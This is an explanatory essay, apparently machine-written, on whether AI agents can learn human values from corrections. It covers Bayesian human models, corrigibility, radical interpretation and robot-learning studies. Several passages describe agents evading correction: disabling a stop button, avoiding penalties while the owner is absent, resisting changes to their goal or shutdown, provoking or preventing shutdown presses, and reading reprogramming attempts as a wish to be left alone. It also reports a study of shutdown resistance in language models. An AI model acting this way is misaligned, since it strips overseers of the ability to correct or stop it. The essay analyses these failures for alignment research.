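# Can an agent learn human values from correction when it needs those values to understand the correction?

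## What does an agent need before it can learn values from correction?

Value learning is the problem of building machines that find out what people want and then act on it. The usual alternative is for a programmer to write the goal as a reward function, which scores every outcome or action, and to have the machine pursue high scores. An agent is any system that chooses actions, such as a robot arm or a program. An agent might learn from correction, which is when a person stops it, overrides it or changes what it is about to do.

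Writing the goal down goes wrong because most goals have more parts than anyone thinks to list. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, describes a 2002 case in which the researchers Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm (a search method that breeds and selects designs) to produce an oscillating circuit. The algorithm turned the tracks of its own motherboard into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. This satisfied the reward function, which measured only whether the output oscillated. Soares cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's explanation that when a system optimises over many variables but its objective mentions only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. A more capable agent searches more widely and finds more solutions of this kind. Forbidding them one at a time does little, because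 the search then finds a similar solution that is still allowed.

Soares points out that nobody can write out a rule for recognising a cat in a video either, yet a system can learn to do it from labelled examples. Corrections are attractive examples because people supply them anyway. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) describe people as leaking information about what they want whenever they push a robot aside or switch it off in a panic. Noticing a mistake also takes less skill than demonstrating the right move, as Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLIF*.

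### Command, reward or evidence

Suppose a household robot is carrying laundry to a bedroom. The shortest route crosses a pale rug, the robot's wheels are muddy, and its owner presses the stop button. What the robot does now and tomorrow depends on how its designers designed it to treat that button press.

If the robot treats the press only as a command, it halts but doesn't change its estimate of a good route, so it will cross the rug again tomorrow. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) calls such a robot blindly obedient because it carries out whatever order the person has just given, even when a child switches a self-driving car to manual by accident. Some designers want an agent that learns nothing from being stopped. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong set out to make an agent that halts when interrupted and otherwise learns as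 though it would never be interrupted again. They proved that a standard algorithm called Q-learning already has this property, because it scores each action by the best action that could follow, whatever the agent did next. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm that uses the action actually taken, needs a small modification. But they assume that the operator has already designed a correct reward function, so the agent doesn't need to learn its goal from being stopped. Their approach doesn't help an agent that is still finding out what its goal should be.

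If the robot treats the button press as a penalty, it may well go round the rug next time. Luo and colleagues built a system that works this way. It scores the step just before a human intervention as −1 and every other step as 0, then trains the robot to collect as few penalties as it can. Across simulated control tasks, it did on average two to three times as well as the best methods that copy the person's corrective movements. The design makes sense because a correction isn't always good behaviour to copy. When a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision, the car does better to learn to avoid such situations than to imitate the braking. But the score improves whenever stops become rarer, for whatever reason. The robot with the muddy wheels can avoid a penalty by going round the rug, but also by crossing it while its owner is out or, if it has the means, by disconnecting the button.

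The same distortion can arise without an explicit penalty. In an example from Orseau and Armstrong, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Fetching therefore averages 0.5 per job, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person only wanted to keep it out of the rain.

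Rewarding the agent for shutting down is not an easy fix either. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that gets its ordinary reward if nobody presses the shutdown button and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the agent can make a press less likely by giving up some reward. The paper proves that it will do so if the fixed reward is low enough. If the fixed reward is high enough, the agent will instead give up some reward to provoke a press, conceivably by doing harm on purpose. In the simplest case, a carefully matched reward removes both incentives, but it does so by making the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the button.

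People seem to use praise and blame to comment on actions rather than to reinforce them. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* reports two experiments in which people trained a virtual animal, first by judging isolated actions and then by giving feedback as it learned. A model in which the teacher comments on the action fitted their feedback better than one in which the learner adds up rewards. *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, compared the same two hypotheses and reached the conclusion in its title.

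The remaining option is for the robot to treat the press as evidence. It works out what its owner would have to want for a press to be likely, and shifts its beliefs that way. It then goes round the rug tomorrow whether or not she is at home, and it has at least one reason to leave the button working, since a dead button yields no information. But the evidence can be weak, or other evidence can outweigh it. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot that optimally infers its owner's preferences from her orders does at least as well for her, on average, as one that obeys blindly. It does better only by sometimes disobeying, and the proof holds only if the robot's assumptions about her are right.

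### From a press of the button to a belief about wants

Write θ for the unknown part of what the owner wants. An agent that treats corrections as evidence updates its beliefs about θ by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | correction) ∝ P(correction | θ) · P(θ)

The agent starts with a set of possible θ and a probability for each, P(θ), called the prior. When the owner makes a correction, the agent works out how likely the owner would be to make it if each θ were true. It multiplies each likelihood by the prior for that θ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Then it chooses the action that does best according to its updated beliefs.

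The term P(correction | θ), the human model, contains everything that connects what people do with what they want. The standard way to specify it comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for this in 2000. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, the researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell described inverse reinforcement learning as the opposite of planning. It takes in actions and produces a reward function that would account for them, whereas a planner uses a reward function to produce actions.

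If people always did the best thing open to them, each choice would rule out every θ on which something else was better. People slip, so most of this work assumes a noisy chooser:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β · value)

Value here means how good the option is by the person's own standards. The rationality parameter, β, is how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero the choice is random, and as β grows the person picks the best option almost every time. Bradley and Terry used a version of the formula for paired comparisons in 1952, and Luce built a theory of individual choice on it in 1959. Jeon and colleagues also derive it from a weak assumption, that a person on average gets within some fixed distance of the best available reward. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this assumption, the formula describes the one that makes the fewest further assumptions (the one with maximum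 entropy). A larger distance means a lower β.

A stop button does not look like a choice between options, since nobody shows the owner a menu. Jeon and colleagues supply one. She could press or do nothing, and each option corresponds to a course of behaviour by the robot. Pressing means that it moves as far as it has got and then stands still for the rest of the time; doing nothing means that it completes its route. A press is then a comparison between the two:

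P(stop | θ) = exp(β · value of standing still) / [exp(β · value of standing still) + exp(β · value of going on)]

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are two candidates for θ. If the owner minds mud on the rug, continuing is worth −2 to her. If she cares only about the laundry, continuing is worth +2. Standing still is worth 0 either way. The robot initially assigns a 20% probability to her minding the mud.

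| β | P(stop) if she minds | P(stop) if she doesn't | Belief that she minds, after one press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 65% |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 99% |

The owner, the rug and the press are the same in every row. Only the robot's assumption about the owner's reliability differs, and depending on that assumption, what the robot learns from the press ranges from nothing to near certainty.

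### What the designers supply

Before the agent can learn anything from its first correction, it needs a set of possible θ, a prior over that set, a human model, and an aim that makes the agent act on what it infers.

The set limits what the agent can come to believe. If every candidate θ concerns the speed of the laundry, no number of presses will teach the robot about rugs, and it will have to treat each press as a mistake. There is no agreed list of candidates. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argued that none of the proposals for value learning had satisfactorily defined human values. The economist's utility function, which ranks options by what a person would choose, does not properly represent a drug addict who wants the drug and also wants not to want it. It also leaves out the reasons behind preferences, which people need when circumstances change. American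 law once gave landowners unlimited rights to the space above their land, which became absurd once there were aeroplanes. Lawmakers could revise the rule because they knew its purpose, and they could not have worked out how to revise it from a record of the old preference alone.

The agent can tolerate more error in its prior than in its model of the human. With β at 1, the press in the table raised the robot's probability from 20% to 65%. If the robot had started at 1%, the same press would have raised it to only about 7%. More presses can make up the difference, as long as the prior gives the true θ some probability and the human model is sound.

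That second condition is demanding, because β is only one part of the human model. The designers must also specify which options the person was choosing among, and Jeon and colleagues warn that an agent can get this wrong because it never observes the options. Recent data suggest that common assumptions about when people intervene are also wrong. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks and recorded when they took over. Earlier models assumed that people react to a bad action as it happens. In these recordings, the quality of the robot's current action was nearly the same whether or not people took over, but takeovers differed in that progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. The corrections were often poor. The study is a small pilot, but it applies directly to the rug example. If the owner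 pressed stop because the robot had spent a minute in the doorway without making progress, the press is not evidence about mud, but a robot with the usual human model will still draw a confident conclusion from it.

The aim is easy to overlook because people who understand a wish so often care about it too. In Soares's counterexample, humans have worked out that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but have not concluded that they ought to give up contraceptives. An agent could likewise estimate θ accurately and do nothing with the estimate unless its designers build it to pursue θ. They also have to specify for whom the agent should pursue it. Hadfield-Menell gave Filan the example of a robot that watches someone's morning routine, infers a reward function and naively optimises it. The robot will wash its own face and try to drink the coffee, when the point was to have coffee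 ready for the person. He was arguing for assistance games, in which human and agent share one reward function that only the human knows.

### Where the idea came from

Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) is an early formal statement of value learning. It argues that if reinforcement learning produced machines far more intelligent than people, they would pursue expected reward, which is not what humans want. Dewey instead defined "value learners", agents that start out not knowing which utility function they are to maximise and learn about it as they go. Their designers must first tell them what counts as evidence about that function. This in effect requires the designers to supply the human model, and the charge that value learning is circular starts from that requirement.

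Soares and colleagues argued that an agent that maximises some function U will, by default, resist a change to U, because U scores higher if the agent keeps maximising it. This holds even if the agent knows that its programmers meant something else. They called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it and any agents it builds. Their test case was the shutdown problem, which is to find a utility function for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the press, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise does its normal work. They found no solution that met every condition.

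Researchers disagree about how much current AI systems resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem (2026)* accepts that some leading models resist it in some situations. In tests the paper discusses, Schlatter and colleagues told models, partway through a series of questions, that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown script. They counted a model as resistant if it still managed to answer later questions. The paper argues that, for twelve of the models, most of the results could equally be evidence against widespread resistance.

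Soares and colleagues considered and rejected one apparent remedy, which is to make the agent uncertain about its utility function. Their example is an agent built to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to be able to voice dissatisfaction if it alarms them. The agent will investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it will still resist when they try to switch it off to end the drugging. The mistake is in the rule it uses to infer what people want from how they react, and it has no other rule for judging a correction to that one.

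## Is the problem a vicious circle?

The drugging example suggests a more general argument, that no agent can learn human values from correction:

1. An agent can learn what people want from a correction only if it already has a human model.
2. Corrections cannot show the agent which human model is right, because the same corrections fit many different pairs of values and human models.
3. So the designers have to supply the human model.
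4. Specifying the human model is specifying human values at one remove.
5. The agent must also care already about what corrections indicate. That concern is itself a value, and the designers have to specify it too.
6. The designers cannot specify human values, which is why they turned to corrections.
7. So no agent can learn human values from correction.

Premise 1 follows from Bayes' rule, but the rest of the argument conflates three separate worries. Premise 2 concerns evidence, premise 4 concerns how much the designers have to write, and premise 5 concerns the agent's motives. Fixing one may not fix the others. For instance, an agent with a perfect model of humans might still not care what people want.

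### One box and two ways of pressing stop

A robot clearing out a garage starts to discard a box, and its owner presses stop. Before that, the robot thought she was equally likely to want the box kept or discarded. What it should believe now depends on how it assumes owners use the button.

| Assumed use of the button | P(stop) if she wants it kept | P(stop) if she wants it gone | Belief in "kept" after one press |
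|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unrelated to wants | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Contrary | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The first result is (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9, and the others are calculated the same way. With the muddy robot and the rug, a wrong β made the robot learn too slowly or too fast, but a press never shifted its belief in the wrong direction. The contrary model, which amounts to a negative β, makes the robot draw the opposite conclusion from a press.

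An ordinary mistake is enough to produce a contrary owner. If she wants the box gone but wrongly thinks the robot is carrying it back into the garage, she will press stop. De Font-Reaulx (2025) gives a similar case in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf, either because he wants anchovies or because he wants tuna and thinks the can contains it. An observer who already knows that Ben hates anchovies can work out that he has made a mistake. But somebody must have given the observer that knowledge, or the observer must have inferred it from Ben's earlier behaviour using an earlier human model.

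Suppose the robot's designers would rather not choose. They give the reliable and the contrary model equal weight and leave the robot to find out which is right. It now has four hypotheses, each starting at 0.25. If what the owner wants and how she uses the button both stay the same, then after n presses their relative weights are:

- she wants it kept and is reliable: 0.9ⁿ
- she wants it kept and is contrary: 0.1ⁿ
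- she wants it gone and is reliable: 0.1ⁿ
- she wants it gone and is contrary: 0.9ⁿ

P(kept | n presses) = (0.9ⁿ + 0.1ⁿ) / (2 × (0.9ⁿ + 0.1ⁿ)) = 0.5

The robot's probability that the owner wants the box kept stays at 0.5, whether she presses once or a thousand times. After three presses, the robot is more than 99% sure that she is either reliable and wants the box kept, or contrary and wants it gone, but it can't tell which. Seeing her let it carry on doesn't help either, because every hypothesis about a reliable owner has a counterpart about a contrary one that predicts exactly the same behaviour.

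Premise 2 therefore describes a shortage of evidence that more evidence of the same kind can't fix. An impossibility theorem extends this result far beyond buttons, and breaking the tie requires an assumption that the presses don't supply. The robot had two unknowns, wants and habits, and too few equations to solve for them. But its reasoning wasn't circular, because it considered both together without having to know either one first.

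### Radical interpretation

Philosophers of language discussed this kind of tie long before anyone proposed value learning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes W. V. O. Quine's version, in which a translator meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "gavagai". The translator writes down "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" fits just as well, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of one. Pointing at more rabbits doesn't break the tie, just as pressing stop more often doesn't. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. That conclusion need not apply to the box, because there is presumably a fact about whether the owner wants it kept or gone.

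Quine's student Donald Davidson widened the problem from translating sentences to interpreting a speaker. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas (2017), in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe the circle he faced. The interpreter has to know what the speaker believes to find out what a sentence means, and has to know what the sentence means to find out what the speaker believes. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and coherent, by the interpreter's own standards, and uses that assumption to work out the meanings. He thought this assumption was part of interpretation itself. If it failed completely, the interpreter would have no reason to credit the speaker with beliefs or a language at all.

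David Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) includes desires as well. Its interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis asked how the physical facts settle the mental ones, and his answer relied on principles about how beliefs, desires and behaviour normally fit together. One of these requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does, which Lewis spelled out as maximising expected utility. The noisy chooser of inverse reinforcement learning is a looser version of the same idea. In the garage example, the principle counts against an owner who presses contrarily for no reason, but it is consistent with an owner who wants the box gone and thinks it is coming back in.

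Lewis's principle of charity requires an interpreter to represent Karl, the person being interpreted, as believing what he ought to believe and desiring what he ought to desire. Lewis took "ought" to mean by our own lights, since he saw no better reason to go by an opinion we don't hold. In its crude form, the principle has the interpreter attribute their own beliefs and desires to Karl wherever Lewis's other principles allow. Lewis preferred a more forgiving form, in which the two need only share a system of basic intrinsic values that, combined with each person's beliefs, would yield roughly what that person wants. Even that is an idealisation, since training can change basic values too; Karl may, for example, have learned to like raw eel.

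This principle would have the robot suppose that its owner can see which way the box is moving, which is not an assumption about values. But the principle also covers desires, and there it plainly does make assumptions about values. So charity does let the interpreter begin, but to interpret desires, the interpreter has to assume some at the start. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, observe that three charitable interpreters with different desires and evidence will read the same person in three different ways. A human interpreter at least has human desires to start from. A robot that charitably ascribed its own goals to its owner would conclude that she wanted whatever it was already pursuing, so its designers would have to specify which desires it should start from.

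Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that none of decision theory's existing representation theorems offers a way round this. These theorems prove that if someone's preferences are orderly enough, one can calculate from them numbers that represent her beliefs and desires. But in Richard Jeffrey's theory, which both Lewis and Davidson relied on, preferences fix only the product of how probable a thing is and how much the person wants it. Roughly speaking, a prospect worth 2 to her could be an even chance of something worth 4 or a one-in-four chance of something worth 8. Her preferences can therefore leave open whether she thinks it more likely that her career will go well and it will snow in London, or that her career will go well and it will snow in Copenhagen. Other theorems leave less open, but they require more consistency than real people have, or they need facts about her mind that the interpreter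 is still trying to discover.

Looking inside her head would not be enough either. A brain scan would give the interpreter more data, but the interpreter would still need a rule for reading it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour to go on, while Lewis's could also use internal mechanisms. But he adds that nobody has anything close to a complete theory of when a physical state counts as a belief or a desire with a particular content.

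Lewis believed that finding two perfect solutions that differed in more than grammar would prove that "we have not yet found all the constraints". He called this a credo and gave no proof of it. For an engineer, it amounts to advice to keep adding assumptions until one answer is left, and the kind of assumptions added matters a good deal.

### Is a human model a set of values in disguise?

The owner does the same thing in both cases, but the robot keeps the box if its designer picks the reliable row of the table and throws it away if the designer picks the contrary row. To that extent, premise 4 is right. Once the behaviour and the prior are fixed, the choice of human model determines which values the agent infers.

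Stuart Armstrong's essay *Learning values, or defining them?* takes the point further by arguing that most proposed procedures for learning human values are really definitions of those values, though researchers often write as though they were estimating a true reward function. Armstrong compares the question of whether there is a teapot somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars with the question of who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which the referee allowed a goal that Maradona had scored with his hand. Searching the solar system would help answer the first question. Everyone already knows the relevant facts about the match, so the second answer depends on whether "won" means the official result or a fair victory. If human values are like the match, a designer who finds a fault in the procedure should ask whether it is still an acceptable definition,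 rather than how to make it more accurate.

Designers cannot settle at least some of these choices by observing people's behaviour. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who smokes only because she wrongly believes that it will hardly affect her health. If she stops a robot from throwing out her cigarettes, the robot could take this as evidence of what she wants, or try to work out what she would want if she knew the risks. She behaves the same in either case, so the designers cannot learn from watching her whether the robot should serve what she wants now or what she would want if she were informed.

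However, the argument works only if choosing a procedure is the same as writing out its results, which it isn't. Premise 6 is plausible if "specify" means stating human values in full. Premise 4 is plausible only if "specify" means picking them out indirectly, as "the tallest person in Peru" picks out someone the speaker has never met and could not describe. The argument relies on the word changing its meaning between the two premises, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

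### How hard is it to specify the procedure?

The main reply to the charge of circularity builds on this gap. Specifying a procedure for finding human values may be far easier than specifying the values themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, puts the question in terms of algorithmic complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. He thinks any direct statement of what people want would be very long. *Complexity of value*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia he wrote for, illustrates this with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake. The list includes life, health, knowledge, beauty, love, adventure and esteem, and its items don't seem to reduce to one another. But all of that complexity must already be in human brains, so a program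 that could read it there would not have to contain it. In Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, Yudkowsky finds it plausible that the shortest program able to work out human values from all the available evidence is much shorter than the shortest direct statement of them.

For example, a program that learns to recognise cats can be far shorter than the recogniser it produces. De Font-Reaulx gives another reason for hope. People hold many of their values for the sake of other values. Someone who wants a flu vaccination probably wants it because she wants to avoid flu, and an agent that knows what she believes about vaccines could infer either want from the other. The same kind of reasoning makes him confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would not like a scorpion in the bedroom. An agent that reasoned this way wouldn't need a correction for every value,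 but it would still need to understand the first few corrections.

Yudkowsky himself thought nobody had such a program. He wrote that, as of 2017, critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal, and nobody had produced satisfactory pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) even for specifying a limited task, such as making a single strawberry with few side effects and then stopping. He had no strong reason to think the program must be long. The difficulty lay in the data. Labels can teach a program about cats because they are mostly right and the program can't tamper with them. Corrections are less dependable because people fail to notice some mistakes until it is too late, and a capable agent may be able to destroy the button or change the person who presses it.

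The best-known informal proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, a goal Yudkowsky suggested for an extremely advanced AI. The AI would do what people now living would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could, and understood and controlled themselves better, so far as most of them would then agree. This extends the everyday courtesy of bringing a friend lemonade when they ask for orange juice and there is none. One attraction is that people might accept the procedure while disagreeing about its results. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* compares them to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but trust the same experimental method to settle it.

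The proposal can be described in a sentence, but the designers would have to specify in a program what that sentence means. Yudkowsky concedes that even phrases such as "know more" seem complicated and value-laden. Better self-control, for example, raises the question of which parts of a person ought to control the others. He suggests that the designers might first need a system that does what it knows they mean, and that they would have to teach it to do this because they could not define it formally. The proposal would then depend on a goal-learning system, and the designers would again face the problem that the proposal was meant to solve.

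Designers would also need some way to recognise a good procedure. If a version of coherent extrapolated volition implied that people had no settled objection to an AI turning them into paperclips, Yudkowsky would suspect that the version was wrong. This check is sensible and isn't circular, because designers can be sure of a few clear cases without being able to state all their values. But many procedures will get the clear cases right and differ elsewhere. A rule that something good has happened whenever people smile would work well enough on a small scale, but a powerful agent could satisfy it in ways that nobody wants.

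If the agent also learned the procedure, it would need a rule for learning procedures, and the designers would face the same questions about that rule. Yudkowsky considered this step and found even fewer ideas to work with. The only one was to set up a signal that marks correct answers and search for programs that fit it, with the same fallible people in charge of the signal. Premise 4 therefore leads to a regress, which ends wherever the designers write something in by hand. The regress is harmless if what they write there is short enough to get right. Such a level is logically possible, but the examples so far give little sign of where it might be.

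### Caring about what corrections indicate

Suppose that the designers have found a perfect human model, but the robot's only goal is to empty the garage. Its owner presses stop because she wants a robot that serves her wishes. The robot can fully understand this and still keep emptying the garage if it can bypass the button, just as people can know that sexual desire evolved because it led to reproduction and still use contraceptives. To change its goal because of what it learns from the correction, the robot would already need to care about her wishes, which is what she is trying to make it do.

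That is a true circle. An agent cannot come to care about what corrections indicate just by treating them as evidence, because the evidence affects its goals only if it already cares. But the circle rules out only that method. Designers can write the concern into the agent's utility function, or they can train the agent with rewards and penalties, which may change how it behaves whether or not it cares what they mean. Premise 5 also does not require anyone to state human values in full, because designers can tell the agent to do whatever its owner wants without specifying what she wants.

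The agent then pursues whatever its model of the human identifies as her wants, so a wrong model brings back the resistance to correction that Soares and colleagues described. Yudkowsky treats this as one part of a problem he calls fully updated deference. In an extreme case, a robot with the contrary model would take its owner's attempts to reprogram it as evidence that she wanted it left alone.

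## How do working systems turn corrections into estimates of what people want?

Robots in several laboratories already learn from people's corrections. Their designers start by choosing a human model themselves and keeping the set of possible θ small, so that a few corrections are enough to distinguish between them.

### Learning from a push

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a coffee mug from a cabinet to a table, and a person pushes the arm down because she thinks the mug is too high. With a standard controller for robots that work near people, the arm gives way like a spring while she pushes and returns to its planned path when she lets go, so she has to keep pushing. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) instead treated the push as evidence about θ and had the arm replan the rest of its trip.

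The robot scores a path by its features, which are measurable properties such as the mug's height above the table. The score, or reward, is a weighted sum of the features, and θ is the list of weights. The designers supply the features, and the robot learns only the weights.

When the person pushes, the robot first estimates the path she would have preferred. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push, keeping the two ends fixed and moving the neighbouring points part of the way. It then compares the two paths and adjusts each weight:

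new weight = old weight + α × (feature total on corrected path − feature total on planned path)

Here is one update with invented numbers, measuring the mug's height in metres at five points.

| Path | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Point 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Corrected | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.6 |

If the old weight is 0 and α is 0.5, the new weight is 0 + 0.5 × (2.6 − 3.0) = −0.2. Height now counts against a path, so the robot carries the mug lower for the rest of the trip, including stretches where nobody has touched it. If the new path's total is 2.4 and a second push lowers it to 2.2, the weight drops to −0.3. If she leaves the arm alone, the weight does not change.

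Bajcsy and colleagues derived the rule from Bayes' rule and the noisy chooser, using approximations that make it fast enough to run while the arm is moving. The rule still contains both the prior and the human model. The variance of the prior is α, which reflects how far off the designers think the starting weight might be. Bajcsy and colleagues fixed β at 1, and any other value would only multiply the size of the step. The direction of the step depends on the assumption that the person's path is an improvement on the robot's. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) state this assumption explicitly in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, a longer account of the method. A robot with the contrary model from the garage example would subtract where this one adds, so the same push would take its weight to +0.2 and it would lift the mug higher.

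Ten people, all with technical backgrounds, tried the method on three tasks: keeping a cup upright, keeping it close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. They pushed with less force and for less time than with the spring-like controller, and the arm's paths came closer to the desired ones. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, and the spring-like controller's at 1.7. They didn't find the learning robot any easier to predict. But Bajcsy and colleagues had no access to the participants' own preferences, so they chose the objective for each task and showed participants the path to aim for. The robot used just two features, its velocity and the one that needed correcting.

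With more features, one push can teach the robot things the person didn't intend. Someone who pulls the mug down towards the table may also pull it towards herself, and the robot will infer that she wants it closer to her body. Losey and colleagues dealt with this by updating only the feature that the push changed most. In simulations with a clumsy corrector, this cut the average number of time steps that needed correction from 5.24 to 3.56. The improvement depends on the further assumption that people mean to change one thing at a time.

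Sometimes a person can't express a preference by pushing a robot's arm. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, put a cup beside a laptop and tried to teach several models that the arm should avoid only the laptop. Moving the arm away from one also moved it away from the other, and no model learned the difference. They then kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop instead. Only the model given hand-built descriptions of the arm's position relative to each object then learned roughly the right preference. They generated all the examples themselves, so the study doesn't show whether ordinary users would correct a robot this way.

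### Every correction is a choice from a set

Jeon and colleagues showed that a robot can interpret the push, the stop button and a spoken complaint in the same way, as a choice between options that each stand for some robot behaviour. The robot therefore doesn't need a separate learning rule for each kind of correction, but the designer has to specify the options for each.

| What the person does | What she could have done | What each option stands for |
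|---|---|---|
| Pushes the arm | Any other push | The planned path, bent to fit that push |
| Gives an instruction | Any instruction the robot can interpret | All the paths that comply with it |
| Praises or scolds | Praise or scold | The robot's path if she praises, the path she expected if she scolds |
| Leaves a room in some state | Leave it in any other state | The things people could have done to leave it that way |

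The set of options matters because a choice gives information only about the options the person passed over. If she tells a robot to keep out of the water, it could comply by standing still. But she could have told it to stand still if she wanted that, and a robot that considers the other instructions she could have given can infer that she wants something else.

The same applies if the robot carries the mug at 60 cm and the person pushes it down to 40 cm. She may want it as low as possible, or at about 40 cm so that it clears a vase. The robot starts by giving these two possibilities equal probability. Suppose that "as low as possible" means table level, that she loses one unit of value for each 20 cm the mug is from her ideal height, and that β is 1.

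If the designer lists only 60 cm and 40 cm as the person's options, her push has a probability of 0.73 under both hypotheses, and the odds stay even. If the designer adds 20 cm to the set, the probability is 0.24 if she wants the mug as low as possible and 0.58 if she wants it at about 40 cm. The robot's belief that she wants about 40 cm rises to 70%. That inference is sensible only if she could have reached far enough to push the arm down to 20 cm.

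Jeon and colleagues include both readings in their survey because some earlier systems compared the corrected path with every path the person could have produced, while others compared it only with the robot's original. The noisy-chooser formula works with either, so a designer can't use it to decide between them. Jeon and colleagues also warn that a robot with a wrong human model may end up with a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) points out that methods like Jeon and colleagues' also need prior information about the tasks a person might have in mind.

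### How people correct and when they step in

People also choose when to step in, and most systems ignore that timing. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used both the timing and the content of 876 corrections by 120 people. The participants watched a robot arm place coloured shapes in holes, and could take hold of it at any point to guide a shape to the hole of the same colour. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, explain that participants believed the robot was learning from them as they went, but it was following planned paths, some of which deliberately led to the wrong place.

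Wang and Fitzgerald trained a value function, which scores a robot arm's behaviour at each moment, and tried four assumptions about what a correction reveals. Two are about how people correct, and assume that the corrected path is better than the rest of the planned path, either on average or at each of 30 matched points. The other two are about when people step in, and assume that the arm's behaviour beforehand either gets steadily worse or improves to a peak and then gets worse.

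They tested the value functions on two tasks. In goal inference, the model calculates, for each point on a grid of possible goals, how well the correction would fit the chosen assumption if that point were the true goal. The better the fit, the higher the probability it assigns to that goal. The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree, to measure the mismatch between these probabilities and a target distribution centred on the true hole. Treating every point on the grid as equally likely would score about 2.8. In forecasting, the model predicts how many seconds remain before the person steps in.

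| Assumption | Goal-inference mismatch | Forecasting error (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Correction better on average | 0.703 | 1.12 |
| Correction better at each point | 0.073 | 1.18 |
| Steady decline before intervention | 0.159 | 0.94 |
| Peak, then decline | 0.239 | 1.11 |

These averages come from the runs used to choose between designs. The content of the correction was more useful than the decline beforehand for estimating the goal, but less useful for estimating the timing. The form of the value function mattered more than which assumption was used. When it was a weighted sum of features, like the reward in the mug example, the mismatch under these four assumptions was between 1.6 and 2.6, so some versions did little better than an even spread. Getting the low figures in the table required a small neural network.

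The researchers then combined the best "how" and "when" models. In the final comparison, the combination had the lowest mismatch in goal inference and came second in forecasting, but it did not differ significantly from the best single-assumption model in either task. The forecasting test was also easier than a real robot's task, because every recording ended in a correction and the model only had to predict when it would come.

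Wang and Fitzgerald trained the models on some participants and tested them on others to see whether the models had merely learned particular people's habits. The combined model did about as well on new participants in both tasks, while an adapted version of an earlier method, MILE, got significantly worse at inferring the new participants' goals. This is good evidence that people supervising this arm on this task correct it in similar ways.

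People may correct a robot differently depending on how often it is right. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise the same kind of task with a robot arm that headed for the right hole either 25% or 75% of the time. People failed to correct 11.3% of the poor robot's mistakes but only 2.8% of the good robot's. They interrupted the good robot in 9.8% of cases where it was about to succeed, compared with 2.0% for the poor robot. On these averages, people were about 44 times as likely to correct the poor robot when it was going wrong as when it was going right, but only about 10 times as likely with the good one. A correction is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake when the robot is usually right. A model of human corrections based only on the arm's current movement won't capture this difference.

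### How practice avoids the circle

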